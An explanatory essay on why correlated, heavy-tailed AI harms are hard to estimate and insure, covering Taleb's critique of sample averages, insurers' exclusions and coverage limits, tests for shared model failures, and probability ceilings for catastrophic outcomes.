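Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, argues that the average of past losses is a poor estimate of the true average when a few events cause most of the losses. The law of large numbers still holds if the true average is finite, but the sample average converges too slowly to be useful. Most samples contain none of the very large events, so most sample averages are too low.

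With an exponent of 1.1 and a minimum loss of $1 million, 93% of losses are smaller than the true average of $11 million. A typical sample of 100 losses averages about $5 million, one of 10,000 averages about $7 million, and one of a million averages about $8.4 million. A company with 100 recorded incidents would therefore probably set aside less than half of what it needs, and its records would not show the shortfall.

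Taleb recommends estimating the exponent from the data and calculating the average from that. This is better because the estimate of the exponent depends on all the losses rather than mostly on the largest, but the range of plausible averages is still wide. If the estimate from 100 losses is 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.3. The average loss is $4.3 million if the exponent is 1.3 and infinite if it is 0.9.

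### How insurers live with large losses

Insurers have covered hurricanes, earthquakes and nuclear reactors without knowing the true average loss, partly by limiting how much they pay. If a policy pays at most $50 million per event, the expected payment in the example is $3.3 million with an exponent of 1.3 and $5.8 million with an exponent of 0.9, so the insurer can set a price without knowing the exponent. But somebody else has to bear the losses above the limit. With an exponent of 1.1, the policy covers about 39% of the expected loss, and the rest falls on the company, its victims or the taxpayer.

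Insurers also add a charge for uncertainty, called loading. Suppose each person harmed in the chatbot example costs the insurer $1 million, and its investors want a 10% return on the money it holds in reserve for bad years. Expected claims are $100 million in both cases. If the risks are separate, a reserve of $30 million covers all but the worst years, and the premium is about $103 million. For the faulty update, the insurer needs a reserve of $9.9 billion, and the premium rises to about $1.1 billion, more than ten times as much for the same expected harm.

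An insurer can pass part of its risk to a reinsurer, which insures insurers and spreads its risks across many countries and industries. This works well for earthquakes, because one in Japan doesn't cause one in Chile. It works less well for AI harms if businesses in both countries use the same model. If the largest possible loss is big enough, each new policy adds more to the potential catastrophic loss than its premium can cover, and pooling fails.

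For disasters with few precedents, insurers describe a scenario, such as a three-day failure of a large cloud provider, work out which customers it would hit, and estimate the loss. Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to do this for AI, with estimates of the loss to expect once in 100 or once in 250 years. They point to nuclear power, where insurers put the rate of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

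That is good evidence that experts can estimate a rare risk from little data. But nuclear insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, and reactors change slowly. AI models change faster, so a scenario written for this year's models may omit failures that appear in next year's.

### Which AI risks insurers will accept

Insurers have money at stake, so their decisions are a useful check on these arguments. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use six criteria for an insurable risk, adapted from a 1982 list by Baruch Berliner:

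- losses happen by chance;
- insurers can estimate how likely and how severe they are;
- losses are independent;
- the largest possible loss has a limit;
- customers can afford a premium that covers the risk;
- the customer does not cause the loss on purpose.

Leung and colleagues judge that invented facts in a model's answers meet all six conditions, because they usually affect one business at a time and cause limited losses. They judge that a fault at a major model supplier fails the conditions on independence, the size of the largest loss and price. They reviewed 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material rather than the contracts, and found none that publicly offered to cover such a fault across many insurers' customers.

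Many insurers have also begun to exclude AI more broadly. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a wider clause from the insurer Berkley, which excludes claims arising from any "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to use AI exclusions, according to Trout and colleagues.

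An insurer might not use the clause even after it is approved. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October, lists AIG and Chubb among the insurers with the option, and AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically. Exclusions are also rarer in other kinds of policy, and Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis from December, says they are not yet common in cyber insurance.

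The reasons insurers give have more to do with a lack of data than with correlated losses. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that they have too little claims history to price losses caused by AI agents. Lawsuits over AI are also increasing. American consumers filed about 800 in 2025, up 140% in a year, according to Trout and colleagues. Many older policies cover AI only because they don't mention it, so insurers have been carrying a risk they never charged for. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way.

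Correlation is one of the reasons, however. Leung and colleagues cite Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who says that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price a supplier's mistake that hits many customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that insurers who do cover AI limit this risk by setting low coverage limits and excluding large-scale failures of model suppliers. This is better evidence about correlation than the general exclusions are, because these insurers cover ordinary AI errors but exclude those that affect many customers at once.

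| Seller | What it covers | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Losses caused by AI agents, if the customer passes an audit | $50 million |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures | $25 million |

Other insurers sell smaller or narrower cover. Coalition, for example, pays for the response to a deepfake. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the leading AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions and says it will advise clients to leave insurers who impose them. Testudo and Marsh both have a commercial interest in AI insurance, as does Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

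Claims so far have been modest. Allianz Commercial is following cases that could cost the whole industry around $100 million, and says AI would not yet rank among its 20 largest causes of loss. This is equally consistent with small, separate harms and with the faulty-update case, in which 99 years in 100 would also look quiet.

### What would show how correlated AI harms are

The easiest evidence to gather would be a record of which AI agents rely on the same models, cloud providers and data sources. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents have these dependencies in common. Such a record would show how many customers one fault could affect, but not how likely the fault is.

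Counts of harm can reveal common causes that have already occurred. If harms are independent and the risk is steady, the variance of weekly counts is about equal to their average. Over a year of weekly counts, the variance would rarely exceed 1.4 times the average by chance, so a larger ratio would suggest that harms come in clusters. A model update, a holiday or a news story could cause a cluster, so researchers would need to compare the clusters with the dates of updates. They could measure frequent, small common causes this way, but a year of data would almost certainly not include a fault expected once in 100 years.

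Testers could also measure whether different companies' models fail together. Suppose two models each fail on one prompt in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about one prompt in a million. If both instead fail on one prompt in 2,000, half of each model's failures are shared, and a business that keeps the second model as a backup would find that it also fails in half the cases where the first one does. Several million ordinary prompts would be enough to measure this, so testers would not have to wait for a disaster.

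Testers can deliberately corrupt one agent in a chain and watch whether the others catch the error or spread it. Trout and colleagues recommend such tests, and guess that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures among many interacting agents.

The strongest evidence would come from a serious fault at a large supplier. Leung and colleagues say they would conclude they had overstated the problem if such a fault caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. In the meantime, they expect insurers to set more explicit limits on coverage for supplier failures. Those limits would reflect insurers' fears, so they would be weaker evidence than claims from an actual failure.

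### Deciding when one outcome is unacceptable

The separate risks and the faulty update both harm 100 people a year on average, so a developer who compares only expected harm has no reason to prefer the separate risks. Most people would see a difference, because an event that harms 10,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals, bankrupt the company and leave victims without compensation.

Insurers limit their chance of ruin by holding enough money to survive a rare bad year, such as the worst in 100 or 250. The choice of year matters a great deal when losses come all at once. In the faulty-update case, the worst year in 50 has no victims and the worst in 250 has 10,000. A developer who adopts this kind of rule should therefore also estimate how severe the harm could be in years worse than the chosen one.

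Repeated risks add up. Suppose every release of a model brings $100 million in benefits and carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is $50 million, so each release looks worthwhile. But over 200 releases, the chance of at least one disaster is 18%, and if it bankrupts the company, there are no later gains to offset it. A company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $20 million per release, which gives it too little reason to be careful.

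American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by dividing the loss. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible beyond that. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, because they expect private insurers to offer almost nothing for disasters above $50 billion. This works only if someone can still pay after the disaster, so it offers no protection against the loss of human control over AI or human extinction.

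Some people hold that certain outcomes are unacceptable at any frequency. Taken literally, this requires a probability of zero, which no test can establish, and forbids almost any action, including delay if delay also carries some risk of disaster. A workable version sets a ceiling on the probability, such as one in a million per year, and rejects any option that might exceed it, whatever its benefits. The developer then has to show that the risk is below the ceiling, not just that the expected harm is small.

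If the evidence can't show that, the developer can still limit the damage. An AI agent that can't transfer more than $10,000 without a person's approval can't lose $1 billion in one transfer, however often it makes mistakes. But a million copies could each lose $10,000 on the same day, so the developer also needs to limit what all the copies can do together. Both limits have to work even when the model fails, so the model must not be able to change them.
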